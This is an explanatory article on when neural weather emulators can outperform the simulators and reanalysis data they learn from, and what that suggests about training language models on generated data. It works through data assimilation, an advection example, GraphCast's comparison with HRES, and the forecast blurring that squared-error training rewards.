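# What weather emulators show about training AI on AI-generated data

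## Simulators, emulators and training on generated data

Numerical weather prediction uses a program called a simulator, which takes an estimate of the present atmosphere and solves the equations of air motion, heat and moisture to forecast the weather. In the past few years, neural networks called emulators have learned to forecast without the equations, by training on decades of atmospheric states that a simulator helped to produce. Some emulators now forecast better than the simulators behind their training data. The US atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR says emulators surpass physics-based models by many metrics and produce forecasts in minutes instead of hours. Gavin (2026) is more reserved in *AI and climate modeling update*, on the climate-science blog RealClimate, saying that leading emulators such as Google's WeatherNext 3 are sometimes better than physics-based models on some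 short-term measures.

Experience with generative models, which produce text and images, seems to suggest the opposite. When each new model trains on the output of earlier ones, accuracy or variety can fall from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this decline, known as model collapse, to wide attention. In both fields a student network learns from a teacher's output, but some students end up better than their teachers and others much worse. Much of the difference probably comes from what the teacher's output contains, and the weather data is less purely simulated than it sounds.

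### How a simulator steps forward, and what an emulator learns

A simulator stores the atmosphere as numbers on a grid. SPEEDY, a coarse research model that Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, use in their experiments, has 96 by 48 grid points at each of eight levels. At every point it keeps two wind components, temperature and humidity, with surface pressure on top of that, which comes to about 152,000 numbers. In the simplest scheme, the program computes from these numbers how fast each of them is changing, multiplies that rate by a short time step and adds the result to the old value. If the equations give a warming of 0.4 °C per hour at some point and the step is a quarter of an hour, the new temperature there is 0.1 °C higher. Then the program starts again from the new state. SPEEDY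 needs 24 quarter-hour steps to move six hours ahead. Operational models have finer grids and more careful formulas, but the pattern is the same, and Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, writes it as

$$u^{[n+1]} = P\left(u^{[n]}\right)$$

where $u^{[n]}$ is the state after $n$ steps and $P$ is the simulator's rule for taking one step.

The rule is almost never exact. A grid misses anything smaller than its spacing, and a time step misses changes that happen within it. Programmers also take shortcuts to save computing time, such as stopping an iterative calculation before it has settled. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) shows that, for simple equations, the resulting errors are systematic. For example, a basic scheme for simulating how a steady wind carries a substance always smears out fine detail, by an amount one can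 calculate in advance.

The simplest way to train an emulator is to run the simulator from many starting points, save the states and pair each one with the next. The network receives the earlier state and predicts the later one. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, usually measured as the mean squared difference between the predicted and saved states. The network therefore learns from the simulator's approximate solutions, including their numerical errors, rather than from the equations themselves. The saved states can also be much further apart in time than the simulator's own steps. Elliott and colleagues put the usual spacing for weather networks at between 1 and 24 hours. A network with a six-hour step covers in one pass what takes SPEEDY 24 steps.

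For a longer forecast, the network needs a rollout, in which its output becomes its next input. A ten-day forecast at six-hour steps takes 40 passes. Each pass starts from a slightly wrong state and adds more error, and after the first pass the network is working on inputs that no simulator produced. Training often scores only a single step. Köhler argues that how fast errors grow therefore matters more than their size at any one step, since a network that is slightly less accurate than another over one step can be more accurate over a long rollout.

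### Data assimilation and reanalysis

Most of the emulators that beat operational simulators were trained on data that combines simulation with measurements through a procedure called data assimilation.

A forecast needs a starting state, and observations alone cannot supply one, because stations, balloons and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly. Forecasting centres therefore begin with a first guess, typically a forecast that started one to six hours earlier, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Introduction to Data Assimilation* (2023), and correct it with new observations. The corrected state is the analysis. Fisher (2013), in *Assimilation Algorithms*, traces the idea of starting from a previous forecast to Gilchrist and Cressman in 1954. For one quantity at one place, say the temperature over a town, the correction is

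analysis = first guess + K × (observation − first guess)

with K between 0 and 1. At K = 0 the observation has no effect, and at K = 1 it replaces the first guess entirely. The best value depends on how wrong each of the two tends to be. Suppose that both are right on average and that their errors are unrelated, as a University of Reading (2024) lecture does for the temperature of a room. Write $\sigma_b$ for the typical error of the first guess and $\sigma_o$ for that of the observation. The analysis then has an error variance of $(1-K)^2\sigma_b^2 + K^2\sigma_o^2$, which is smallest at

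$$K = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}.$$

In one example, the first guess is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The second error is large because a thermometer in one valley is a poor measure of a whole grid cell. K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the analysis is 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4 °C. Its typical error is about 0.9 °C, slightly smaller than that of either input. But the first guess, which came from a simulator, gets four fifths of the weight. If that simulator runs 1 °C too cold over this town and nobody has corrected for it, the analysis will be 0.8 °C too cold on average.

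The simulated share also contains information from observations. Another University of Reading (2026) lecture describes the procedure as a cycle in which each analysis starts the forecast that becomes the next first guess, so the simulator carries yesterday's measurements into today's estimate. Real systems also correct enormous numbers of values together, and one thermometer can shift the analysis at neighbouring points. Where instruments are scarce, most of the estimate comes from the simulator.

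A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of archived observations. The best known, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Its simulator is the 2016 version of the centre's forecasting model, the IFS, according to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*. Most of the AI weather models now available, including the centre's emulator, AIFS, were trained on ERA5, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis*.

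Elliott and colleagues point out that the training process has no information about the errors in the analyses. A network would therefore be trained to treat the 10.4 °C above as correct, with no way to separate the thermometer's contribution from the simulator's. A network that forecasts better than the IFS is also not necessarily more accurate than its training data. A five-day IFS forecast contains no measurements from those five days, while the ERA5 states used as the network's training targets contain measurements up to the hour in question. Those targets combine the simulator with a steady supply of observations, which makes them a better source of training data than the simulator alone.

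### The same arrangement in language models

Developers of language models use generated data in several ways. One, called distillation, is to train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the student as commonly a smaller and more efficient model. For example, a company might collect its large chatbot's answers to a million customer questions, then train a smaller model, which can run on a phone, to give the same answers.

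Synthetic data is the broader term for any training data that a model or simulator generated, rather than data that people measured or wrote. For example, if a language model writes thousands of algebra problems with worked solutions, and developers add them to their next model's training text, those problems and solutions are synthetic data, whether or not the next model is supposed to imitate the first.

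Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. A common example of a single step is a coding model that finds and fixes faults in the software used to train its successor. The process becomes recursive when the successor takes over that job and does it better. AI systems can help through software and experiments without adding any generated text to the training data, so results about synthetic data apply to only one of the ways they can contribute.

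Few authors have compared weather emulation with any of this. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, come closest. They believe theirs is the first AI weather model trained on data from another AI model, and they borrow the word "distillation" for this. Their motivation comes from language models, which improved as developers enlarged the models and the training data together. Weather models had grown, but the ERA5 record had stayed the same length. *Static and Dynamic Diffusion Emulators* applies the idea of model collapse to simulated turbulence, where emulators retrained on their own output got worse. Köhler mentions language models mainly as a contrast, since their text comes from the world and an emulator's data come from a solver. None of these works discusses at length when lessons from one field should hold in the other. The following sections therefore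 compare two literatures that have mostly developed separately.

### Where a student's errors come from

It helps to split what the student gets wrong into three parts. Write the teacher's output for a given input as

teacher = truth + b + e

where b is the teacher's systematic error, the same whenever that input comes up, and e is its random error, which averages to zero. A student that minimizes mean squared error over very many examples moves toward the average of the teacher's outputs for each input. The average of e is zero, so the random error drops out. The average of b is b, and it stays. The student also adds an error of its own, s, because its structure suits some patterns better than others or because it saw too few examples:

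student = truth + b + s

The teacher's mean squared error is then $b^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random part, and the student's is $(b+s)^2$. In the temperature example, $b$ was 0.8 °C in size and $\sigma$ was about 0.9 °C, so the teacher's overall error was about 1.2 °C. A student that averaged away all the randomness and added no error of its own would be 0.8 °C too cold. That is a smaller error than the teacher's, even though the student was trained on no better measurements.

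In practice, the first guess comes from the previous analysis, so part of its "random" error is predictable from the state the network receives as input. The network can learn that part along with the weather, and averaging removes only the rest. The distinction between random and systematic error is still useful, and it applies to other kinds of generated data, such as film reviews that a language model has labelled as favourable or hostile. A student model trained on enough of these reviews can learn the right rule even if one label in ten is wrong at random. But if the labelling model marks every sarcastic review as favourable, the student will learn to do the same, and adding more of its labels won't correct the error.

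A simulator that gives the same output every time it starts from the same state has no random error in this sense, so $\sigma$ is zero. The student can then be more accurate than its teacher only if its own error cancels some of the teacher's. The structure of a network can make this happen with some regularity, rather than only by chance.

More often, the student model's own errors only make its results worse. Gavin reports that emulators trained on ERA5 give diverse and mostly unreliable results in a simple test where ocean temperatures are raised by the same amount everywhere. He attributes this to persistence. The networks learn that tomorrow usually resembles today, so they stay near the old temperatures where a physics-based model would warm up. Landsberg (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that two weather networks, FourCastNet and Pangu, predicted northern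 winter land temperatures for 2020–2025 that were too cold and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The bias was strongest for the hottest temperatures, which suggests that the training data contained too little modern heat.

A shortage of examples is also why imperfect generated data can be useful. Martin and colleagues argue that, for forecasts weeks ahead, some 40 years of reanalysis contain so few independent cases that a large network overfits them. In the terms used here, s is large. Thousands of simulated years can shrink s, but they also bring in the simulating model's b. Whether this helps overall depends on the sizes of s and b, and on whether some real data remain to correct the bias afterwards.

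### What counts as exceeding the teacher

Claims that a student has surpassed its teacher can mean at least three things. The strict meaning is that the student has a smaller error than the teacher for the same starting state and forecast time. Koehler and Thuerey define this as the student's error divided by the teacher's, with both measured against a more accurate reference. A ratio below 1 means the student is more accurate.

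A student may also outperform its teacher at a task the teacher was not built for. The network that Martin and colleagues trained predicts the average weather of a week about four weeks away in a single pass, whereas a model with six-hour steps needs around 112 steps. Better forecasts at that range would be useful, but they would not show whether the student predicts hour-to-hour changes in the atmosphere any better than the teacher.

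Often an emulator's only advantage is that it needs less computation. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most basic climate emulators as surrogates that reproduce a physical model, including its biases, with less computation. Although this doesn't make individual runs more accurate, it can improve accuracy indirectly, because a forecaster who can do a thousand runs learns more about rare events than one who can do only fifty.

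Even in the strict sense, whether a student beats its teacher depends on what their errors are measured against. Suppose the real temperature is 20 °C, the teacher gives 21 °C and the student gives 20.3 °C. The student is closer to the real temperature, with an error of 0.3 °C compared with the teacher's 1 °C. But if the teacher's output is treated as the truth, the student has an error of 0.7 °C and the teacher has none. Koehler and Thuerey warn that benchmarks can penalize the better emulator in this way when their training and test data come from the same solver. A student language model is at the same disadvantage when its teacher grades it.

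ERA5 poses a milder version of the problem. It is the usual training target, and Schmidt and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often treat it as a proxy for observations. If ERA5 is too cold over a town, a network that reproduces this bias will score better against ERA5 than one that forecasts the town's temperature correctly. Scoring against thermometer and weather-balloon measurements avoids this, but those measurements also have errors and gaps. Mathematicians can write down exact solutions to a few simple equations, and in those cases it is possible to determine definitively whether a student model is more accurate than its teacher.

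## A neural network more accurate than the coarse solver it learned from

Koehler and Thuerey tested whether a neural network could end up closer to the truth than the crude solver that supplied all of its training data. They used several equations, including one with an exact solution that describes a steady wind carrying smoke along a line. The smoke moves at the speed of the wind, and its pattern keeps its shape. The training used no measurements, no output from a better solver and no penalty for breaking physical laws. The solvers are deterministic, so the network can't gain accuracy by averaging out random errors. TUM, the Munich university where both researchers are based, wrote in its announcement that such networks can outperform their training data "with a few caveats". Those caveats are substantial, and most of them appear in an example small enough to work out by hand.

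Koehler and Thuerey's measure, the student's error divided by the solver's, can change during a rollout. They call it the superiority ratio and compute it separately for each number of steps:

$$\xi^{[t]} = \frac{\text{student's average error after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{solver's average error after } t \text{ steps}}$$

The reference for both errors is either the exact solution or a more careful solver.

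Koehler and Thuerey call it state-space superiority when the ratio is below 1 after a single step. This requires test states that differ from the training states, because a perfectly trained student copies the solver on the training states. They call it autoregressive superiority when the ratio starts at 1 or higher and drops below 1 later in a rollout. In this case, the test states can be of the same kind as the training states, and the gain comes from how errors build up.

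### How the solver damps waves

The wind carries the smoke along a line of cells, three cells to the right in each time step. Koehler and Thuerey write this as γ = −3, where the minus sign marks the direction. The exact solution just shifts the whole pattern by three cells.

Their crude solver uses a method called the implicit upwind scheme. Write $u_j$ for the amount of smoke in cell $j$ before the step and $v_j$ for the amount afterwards. The scheme sets

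$$v_j = u_j - 3\,(v_j - v_{j-1}),$$

so the change in a cell depends on the difference between that cell and its upwind neighbour. The word "implicit" refers to the new values appearing on both sides, which forces the program to solve for all cells together. An explicit version, with old values in the bracket, is easier to compute, but it becomes unstable once the wind crosses more than one cell per step. The implicit version stays stable and pays for this in accuracy. Collecting terms gives $4v_j = u_j + 3v_{j-1}$, and substituting for the neighbour again and again gives

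$$v_j = \tfrac{1}{4}u_j + \tfrac{3}{16}u_{j-1} + \tfrac{9}{64}u_{j-2} + \dots$$

The new value is a weighted average over the cell and everything upwind of it. On average the smoke comes from three cells away, as it should, but it comes from a wide range of distances instead of exactly three, and this smears out fine detail.

To measure the smearing, treat the pattern as a sum of waves. A wave with relative mode φ completes φ cycles per cell, so at φ = 0.05 it is 20 cells long. The shortest wave the grid can hold is two cells long, at φ = 0.5. For any such wave, moving one cell upwind amounts to multiplying by $e^{-2\pi i\varphi}$, a complex number of size 1. The solver therefore multiplies the wave by

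$$S(\varphi) = \frac{1}{4 - 3e^{-2\pi i\varphi}}, \qquad |S(\varphi)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{25 - 24\cos 2\pi\varphi}}.$$

The magnitude of $S$ is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that remains after the step, and its angle shows how far the wave has moved. The exact solution preserves the full amplitude, while the solver preserves 0.68 of it for a 20-cell wave and only 0.42 for a 10-cell wave.

### A student with two adjustable numbers

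The simplest student computes each new value from the cell itself and one upwind neighbour:

$$v_j = w_0 u_j + w_1 u_{j-1}.$$

It multiplies a wave by $w_0 + w_1 e^{-2\pi i\varphi}$. Suppose that its training data consists only of 20-cell waves, before and after one step of the solver. The training error is then zero when the two multipliers agree at φ = 0.05:

$$w_0 + w_1 e^{-0.1\pi i} = S(0.05).$$

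The real and imaginary parts of this equation give two conditions for two unknowns, with the solution

$$w_0 = \frac{4 - 6\cos 0.1\pi}{25 - 24\cos 0.1\pi} \approx -0.78, \qquad w_1 = \frac{3}{25 - 24\cos 0.1\pi} \approx 1.38.$$

On 20-cell waves the student now reproduces the solver perfectly, including its loss of about a third of the amplitude. On other waves their results differ. For a 10-cell wave, the student's multiplier has a size of 0.88, compared with 0.42 for the solver and 1 for the exact solution. The student's error is therefore 0.12 and the solver's is 0.58, a ratio of about 0.21. The table gives the share of the amplitude left after one step.

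| Relative mode φ | Wavelength | Exact | Solver | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | uniform smoke | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | none (solver exact) |
| 0.05 (training) | 20 cells | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 cells | 1 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 5 cells | 1 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 cells | 1 | 0.14 | 2.16 | 1.36 |

The solver moves the 20-cell training wave by about 2.2 cells, but the student uses only the values zero and one cell upwind. It has to extrapolate to match the solver's shift, so one of its weights is negative and the other is above 1. Extrapolation exaggerates the differences between neighbouring cells, which are larger in shorter waves. For 10-cell waves, the exaggeration happens to cancel most of the damping that the student copied from the solver. In the notation of the previous section, the student's own error s and the solver's systematic error b have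 opposite signs here.

For waves shorter than about eight cells, the exaggeration is so strong that the amplitude grows. This is tolerable for one step but ruins a rollout. A 5-cell wave has a ratio of 0.47 after one step and about 1.5 after three, and after ten steps the student has made it roughly 22 times too large. The student does even worse on perfectly uniform smoke, shown in the first row of the table. It makes 40% of the smoke vanish at each step, while the solver makes no error. The student would therefore be a poor replacement for the solver, even though it is much more accurate on 10-cell waves.

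The ratio of 0.21 also doesn't account for the wave's position. A 10-cell wave should move three cells, but the solver moves it 1.3 and the student moves it 1.9. If the error is the root-mean-square difference from the exact wave, which depends on both amplitude and position, the ratio is about 0.76, so the student is still more accurate than the solver, but by much less.

### Other teachers and other equations

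When the same two-number student learns from the explicit solver, it recovers that solver's two weights, and the ratio is exactly 1 for every wave. A student of this kind can be more accurate than its teacher only if its structure differs from the teacher's. Koehler and Thuerey also find that training on the exact solution gives a larger gain than training on the implicit solver's output, so crude data is no advantage in itself. The implicit solver is also a fairly weak baseline. The student has no advantage over the explicit solver for almost all waves longer than four cells, within the range where the explicit solver is stable.

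More training data from the solver can also remove the gain. In one experiment, the test wave fitted five times into the line. A student trained only on the wave that fits once had a ratio of 0.57. Training on the first four waves raised the ratio to 0.72, the first seven to 1.00 and the first twenty to 2.30. The student had only two adjustable numbers, so its fit was a compromise between the long waves, which the solver handles fairly accurately, and the short ones, which it damps heavily.

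Diffusion, such as the spreading of heat through a metal bar, is a better-behaved case. The student has the form of an explicit scheme with one free number, the strength of the diffusion, and learns from an implicit solver. In his thesis, Köhler (spelled Koehler on the earlier paper) works through one setting where the training waves are about 6.7 cells long. No wave grows in that setting, and 4-cell waves keep 54% of their amplitude in the exact solution, 67% in the solver's and 59% in the student's.

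For the Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as the electric potential around fixed charges, the student beats the solver on waves longer, rather than shorter, than those it trained on. The crude solver improves a first guess in repeated passes and stops early. The passes correct most short waves quickly and long waves slowly. After ten passes from a guess of zero, the solver has reached 88% of the correct grid solution for 10-cell waves but only 39% for 20-cell waves. The student is the correct grid solution multiplied by one number learned in training. Training on the 10-cell waves sets that number to 0.88, so the student also reaches 88% of the solution for the 20-cell waves.

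In all three examples, the student trains on waves that the solver handles fairly well and is more accurate than the solver on waves that the solver handles badly. The student's structure leads it to apply what it learned from the first kind of wave to the second.

### Neural networks in long forecasts

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than a rule with one or two, so we can learn little about them directly from the algebra. Koehler and Thuerey therefore trained four kinds on the smoke problem, each with about 30,000 weights. A convolutional network computes each cell's new value from nearby cells, using the same weights everywhere. A dilated residual network does the same but skips cells to extend its reach. A Fourier neural operator breaks the whole pattern into waves and adjusts the longest ones, and a transformer can combine any cell with any other. The training set contained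 300 single steps on a line of 100 cells, and every example started from one wave as long as the line.

When the test used the same kind of wave, none of the networks fell below a ratio of 1 on the first step, but nearly all did after a few steps of a 50-step rollout. The solver keeps 97.7% of this wave's amplitude per step, which leaves only 31% after 50 steps, so slightly weaker damping makes a visible difference by the end. A network with weaker damping could still do worse on the first step if it also added a little noise that did not build up. This is one possible explanation. Koehler and Thuerey write that the networks learn dynamics in which errors accumulate more favourably, which describes the result more than it explains it. The algebra above cannot fully explain the networks' gains, because they also gained when they learned from the explicit solver at γ = −0.9, where the two-number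 student could only copy its teacher.

In a harder test, the networks were trained on the longest wave alone and then run from mixtures of the five longest. Only the plain convolutional network generalized about as well as the two-number student, probably because of its small field of view. A network that uses the whole line can fit a rule that works only for one long wave. A local network must compute each new value from a short stretch of the pattern, and similar stretches occur in many other patterns.

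Koehler and Thuerey checked this by changing how far the convolutional network could reach. After ten steps, the ratio was 1.0 with a reach of two cells, 0.73 with four and 0.82 with eleven. The wind carries smoke three cells per step, so a reach of two leaves out information the network needs. A longer reach than necessary lets it reproduce more of the solver's smearing. The results for the Fourier neural operator are less consistent. It did best with two adjustable waves, at 0.59, but eight waves (0.78) beat four (0.90), so adding waves did not always make it worse. Those numbers are also hard to reconcile with the finding that only the convolutional network generalized. Koehler and Thuerey link both sets of results to the same mixed-wave test, yet the best networks in them start at a ratio of about 1.00 and improve only during the rollout.

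### A shock wave that the student had never seen

In the Burgers equation, a fluid carries its own pattern of speeds along, so fast regions catch up with slow ones and form a steep front, called a shock. An implicit solver needs the new speeds to compute the new speeds, so it usually starts from the old ones and repeats the calculation until the result settles. Koehler and Thuerey's crude solver does the calculation only once, so its shock moves at the wrong speed. Their reference solver repeats the calculation until the remaining error falls below 0.00001.

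They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions, on 500 single steps from the start of the crude solver's runs, before any shock had formed. In rollouts it moved the shocks more accurately than the solver did, but only at first. Its error was 14% smaller than the solver's at the third step, equal at the seventh and 11% larger at the tenth. The dilated residual network did better, with an error still 35% smaller than the solver's at the tenth step. The transformer was worse than the solver from the second step onwards and ended 68% worse. Köhler later writes that all the tested architectures improved on the solver in rollouts, but the transformer did not do so on this equation.

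As with the waves, the training data came from the part of the problem the solver handles best. A single pass is nearly enough while the flow is smooth, but its error peaks as the shock forms. Koehler and Thuerey hypothesize that the network implicitly corrects the unfinished calculation and that its convolutions apply the same correction at steep fronts.

They also repeated the experiment with better teachers. When the training solver made two passes per step, the U-Net's best ratio was 0.97. With three passes the ratio never fell below 1, and with four the U-Net's error was at least a third larger than the solver's at every step after the first. The U-Net gained accuracy only because the original teacher was very crude, and running the solver a little longer would probably also have improved accuracy.

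### Where the improvement comes from

All the student's training data comes from the solver, so the student's extra accuracy must come from its structure. The implicit solver mixes smoke from every upwind cell, and a rule that uses two cells cannot reproduce this for all waves at once. Training makes the rule agree with the solver on the training waves, and the rule's structure determines how it treats the others. Koehler and Thuerey's simple students have the form of standard numerical methods, which people designed with the physics in mind, so knowledge of the physics enters through the students' design instead of the data.

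Such assumptions can just as easily be wrong. On the smoke problem, a convolutional network with a reach of one cell had about four times the solver's error, and a Fourier neural operator limited to one wave had about eight times. Köhler lists three conditions for a gain: the network's structure must not match the solver's pattern of errors, the test conditions must differ from the training conditions, and the solver must be crude enough to leave room for improvement. The second condition applies to gains on the first step but not to those that appear only in rollouts.

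In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) got a much less encouraging result, which Koehler and Thuerey contrast with their own. They studied hybrid models, in which an ordinary numerical scheme computes the known terms of an equation and a network supplies a missing one. For the Burgers equation, the missing term was viscosity, the friction that smooths out differences in speed. The teacher computed the fluid's transport with a basic first-order scheme, whose error acts like additional viscosity. One hybrid model used the same scheme for transport, and the other used a sixth-order scheme, which is normally far more accurate on smooth flows.

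The model with the better scheme did worse because its network had to supply the real viscosity and also imitate the teacher's artificial smoothing, which the other model got automatically from its matching scheme. Each model trained on a single run with a peak speed of 2. The mismatched model produced false oscillations even on that run, and it blew up on a run with a peak speed of 13. The matched model put the shock in the wrong place in new runs but kept the general shape. Mohan and colleagues saw the same pattern in an equation for ocean waves. They conclude that when such models work on new cases, it is often because two sets of numerical errors happen to match.

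They scored both models against the teacher's own scheme, so a model that had become more accurate than the teacher would have looked worse. But oscillations and blow-ups are failures against any reference. The result also fits better with Koehler and Thuerey's findings than it first seems to, because in both studies the networks learned the numerical errors that they could represent and that the training data contained. The smoke students lost some of the solver's errors because their structure could not represent them. The hybrid models had a free-form network term, which learned the teacher's smoothing.

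### Choosing what to score against

In the smoke example, scoring against the solver's output would reverse the ranking. On 10-cell waves, the two-number student would have an amplitude error of 0.45 and a perfect copy of the solver would have zero error, although the copy's real error is nearly five times the student's. Koehler and Thuerey recommend scoring against experimental data or high-fidelity simulations where possible.

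In his thesis, published in August 2026, Köhler extends this point to benchmarks in general, where the same solver often generates the training data, provides the reference solution and serves as the baseline the network has to beat. Users of most fixed public datasets cannot separate these roles, so they cannot tell whether a network has learned the physics or the solver's mistakes. He would prefer benchmarks that generate data on demand and use a separate, more accurate solver as the reference.

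He also notes that the networks in his experiments typically reach a relative error of about 1%, and about 0.1% in the best cases, so a student has little chance of overtaking a training solver that is already more accurate than that. The theory and experiments cover only simple equations on evenly spaced grids with periodic boundaries, where smoke that leaves one end of the line re-enters at the other. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but real engineering and weather simulations have more complicated geometry and many interacting processes.

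The thesis relies on the same experiments as the paper and mainly extends it with a proposal for producing training data with less computation. If networks can avoid reproducing some of a solver's errors and cannot benefit from very high accuracy, running every training simulation at full precision wastes computing time. Developers could mix many crude simulations with fewer accurate ones and label each simulation's accuracy for the network. Köhler writes that nobody yet knows how best to divide a fixed amount of computing time among solver accuracy, the number and length of simulations, and network size.

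## GraphCast to WeatherNext 3, models trained on reanalysis and then on observations

The students in the smoke experiments learned only from their solver. GraphCast, a weather emulator from Google DeepMind, learned from a richer source, the ERA5 reanalysis. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compared the emulator with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution forecast, which was then the most accurate single forecast in the world. The emulator had the smaller error on 90.3% of 1,380 targets.

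Whether GraphCast beat its teacher depends on what counts as the teacher. Its forecasts beat those of HRES, a newer, higher-resolution version of the simulator inside ERA5. It could not have beaten ERA5 itself in this test, because Lam and colleagues scored its forecasts against ERA5 as the truth.

GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Lam and colleagues trained it on data from 1979–2017 and tested it on 2018. The 1,380 targets are 69 combinations of variable and height, each at 20 forecast times up to ten days. They scored HRES against the analyses from which later HRES forecasts start, rather than against ERA5, so neither system was penalized for differences between the two sets of analyses. An analysis for 6 a.m. can also use measurements made after 6 a.m. At some times of day ERA5 uses nine hours of later measurements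 while HRES uses three, which would have given GraphCast an advantage, so they started GraphCast only at times when both used three.

GraphCast did worse than HRES mainly in the stratosphere. Without the two highest levels, it was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Its margin was moderate, at about 7–14% for the pressure pattern some five kilometres up. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that using two references also has a drawback, because the HRES analyses have a finer grid than ERA5 and fine detail is probably harder to predict. Tropical cyclones provide a cross-check, since Lam and colleagues measured both systems against the same separate record of storm positions. GraphCast's tracks were more accurate from 18 hours to almost five days ahead.

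### How observations offset the simulator's drift

A simulator's errors build up over a five-day forecast, but in ERA5 new observations keep correcting the simulated state. A network trained on the corrected states can therefore avoid some of those errors.

Suppose the simulator cools a town by 0.05 °C too much in every six-hour forecast, and that observations, which are right on average, get a weight K of 0.2. The analyses then settle at 0.2 °C too cold. Each first guess starts from there and ends 0.25 °C too cold, and the observations remove a fifth of that error, which brings the analysis back to 0.2 °C too cold.

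A network trains on pairs of successive analyses. Both have the same error, so the difference between them is the real change in temperature. GraphCast predicts this difference and adds it to the latest state. In the example, it would learn the correct change even though every state in its training data is wrong.

Now let both systems forecast five days, or 20 steps, from the same analysis. The simulator ends up 0.2 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.2 °C too cold, while the network is still only 0.2 °C too cold. If the simulator's drift per step is $d$, the errors after $n$ steps are

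$$\text{simulator: } \frac{1-K}{K}\,d + n d, \qquad \text{network: } \frac{1-K}{K}\,d.$$

The network avoids the drift but keeps the constant bias of the analyses. Scoring against the analyses would hide that bias, because the network's error would be zero and the simulator's would be 1.0 °C.

Real drift changes with the weather and doesn't add up this neatly, but GraphCast's first few days are consistent with this account. For most variables, its average local biases were smaller than those of HRES up to six days ahead and larger after that. For temperature near the ground, they were smaller only up to four days. The correlation between the two systems' biases also rose, from little or none at the start to as much as 0.6 at ten days. Lam and colleagues do not explain this. GraphCast may have inherited some of the simulator's errors, or the same places may be hard for both systems to forecast.

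A clean test would be to train the same network twice, once on ERA5 and once on uncorrected forecasts from the simulator used to make ERA5. Nobody seems to have published such a test for GraphCast or a similar model. *ACE* (2023) describes an emulator trained on output from a simulator that ran for ten years at a time with no observations to correct it. Its developers wanted a climate model, and they avoided reanalysis partly because the corrections have no clear physical interpretation. For weather forecasting, the corrections are an advantage. But ACE is a different network built for a different purpose, so its accuracy can't substitute for the missing test.

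Elliott and colleagues come nearer to a controlled comparison. They trained the same hybrid of network and simulator either on ERA5 or on analyses made with their own coarse simulator. At the lowest level, training on ERA5 cut the error of the hybrid's analyses by 46.3%, while training on the coarse simulator's analyses raised it by 2.4%. High in the atmosphere, ERA5 cut the error by 35.3% and the coarse simulator's analyses cut it by 17.9%. Both training sets contain observations, however, so this compares good analyses with poor ones and doesn't show what a network would learn from data without observations.

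There is also weaker evidence that networks come to resemble their training data. In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) tested seven AI systems over India and found that most agreed best with ERA5. Aurora, a Microsoft model whose training data included several simulators' forecasts, agreed best with HRES.

GraphCast also depends on the simulator when it makes forecasts. *HealDA* (2026) notes that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and their successors all start from a high-quality analysis, which a conventional forecasting centre has to produce. Lam and colleagues warn against regarding GraphCast as a replacement for conventional methods.

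### Squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Some of GraphCast's advantage could have come from hedging. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the wind will be 20 metres per second in the town it hits and 4 in the other. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 16 in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 128. A forecast of 12 for both towns is always wrong by 8, so its mean squared error is 64. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting a moderate wind in both towns, even though neither will have one.

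GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error over up to 12 successive steps. Lam and colleagues found that training on more steps made its long forecasts more accurate by this measure but also blurrier, unlike a single simulator run, which puts a storm in one place. To test whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead, they smoothed each system's forecasts with a filter fitted to minimize their error. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of targets. Blurring therefore explains few of its wins, though it may explain more of their size, which this percentage doesn't measure.

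Smoothing removes information that people need, such as how strong the storm will be. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, addresses this by producing many forecasts instead of one. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a weather state that could plausibly follow the latest ones, so different noise produces different forecasts. In the example, about half of the forecasts should put the storm in one town and the rest in the other.

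WeatherNext 2, from the same company, also produces a set of forecasts, known as an ensemble, by feeding random noise into the network. It trains on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, $y$ is what happens, and $E$ means the average. The first term measures how far the forecasts miss, and the second, which is subtracted, measures how much they vary. Lower scores are better. An ensemble divided evenly between the two towns scores 8 − 4 = 4. The blurred forecast has no variety, so it scores 8, and picking one town also scores 8 on average. A model therefore scores better if its ensemble includes both possibilities than if it averages them.

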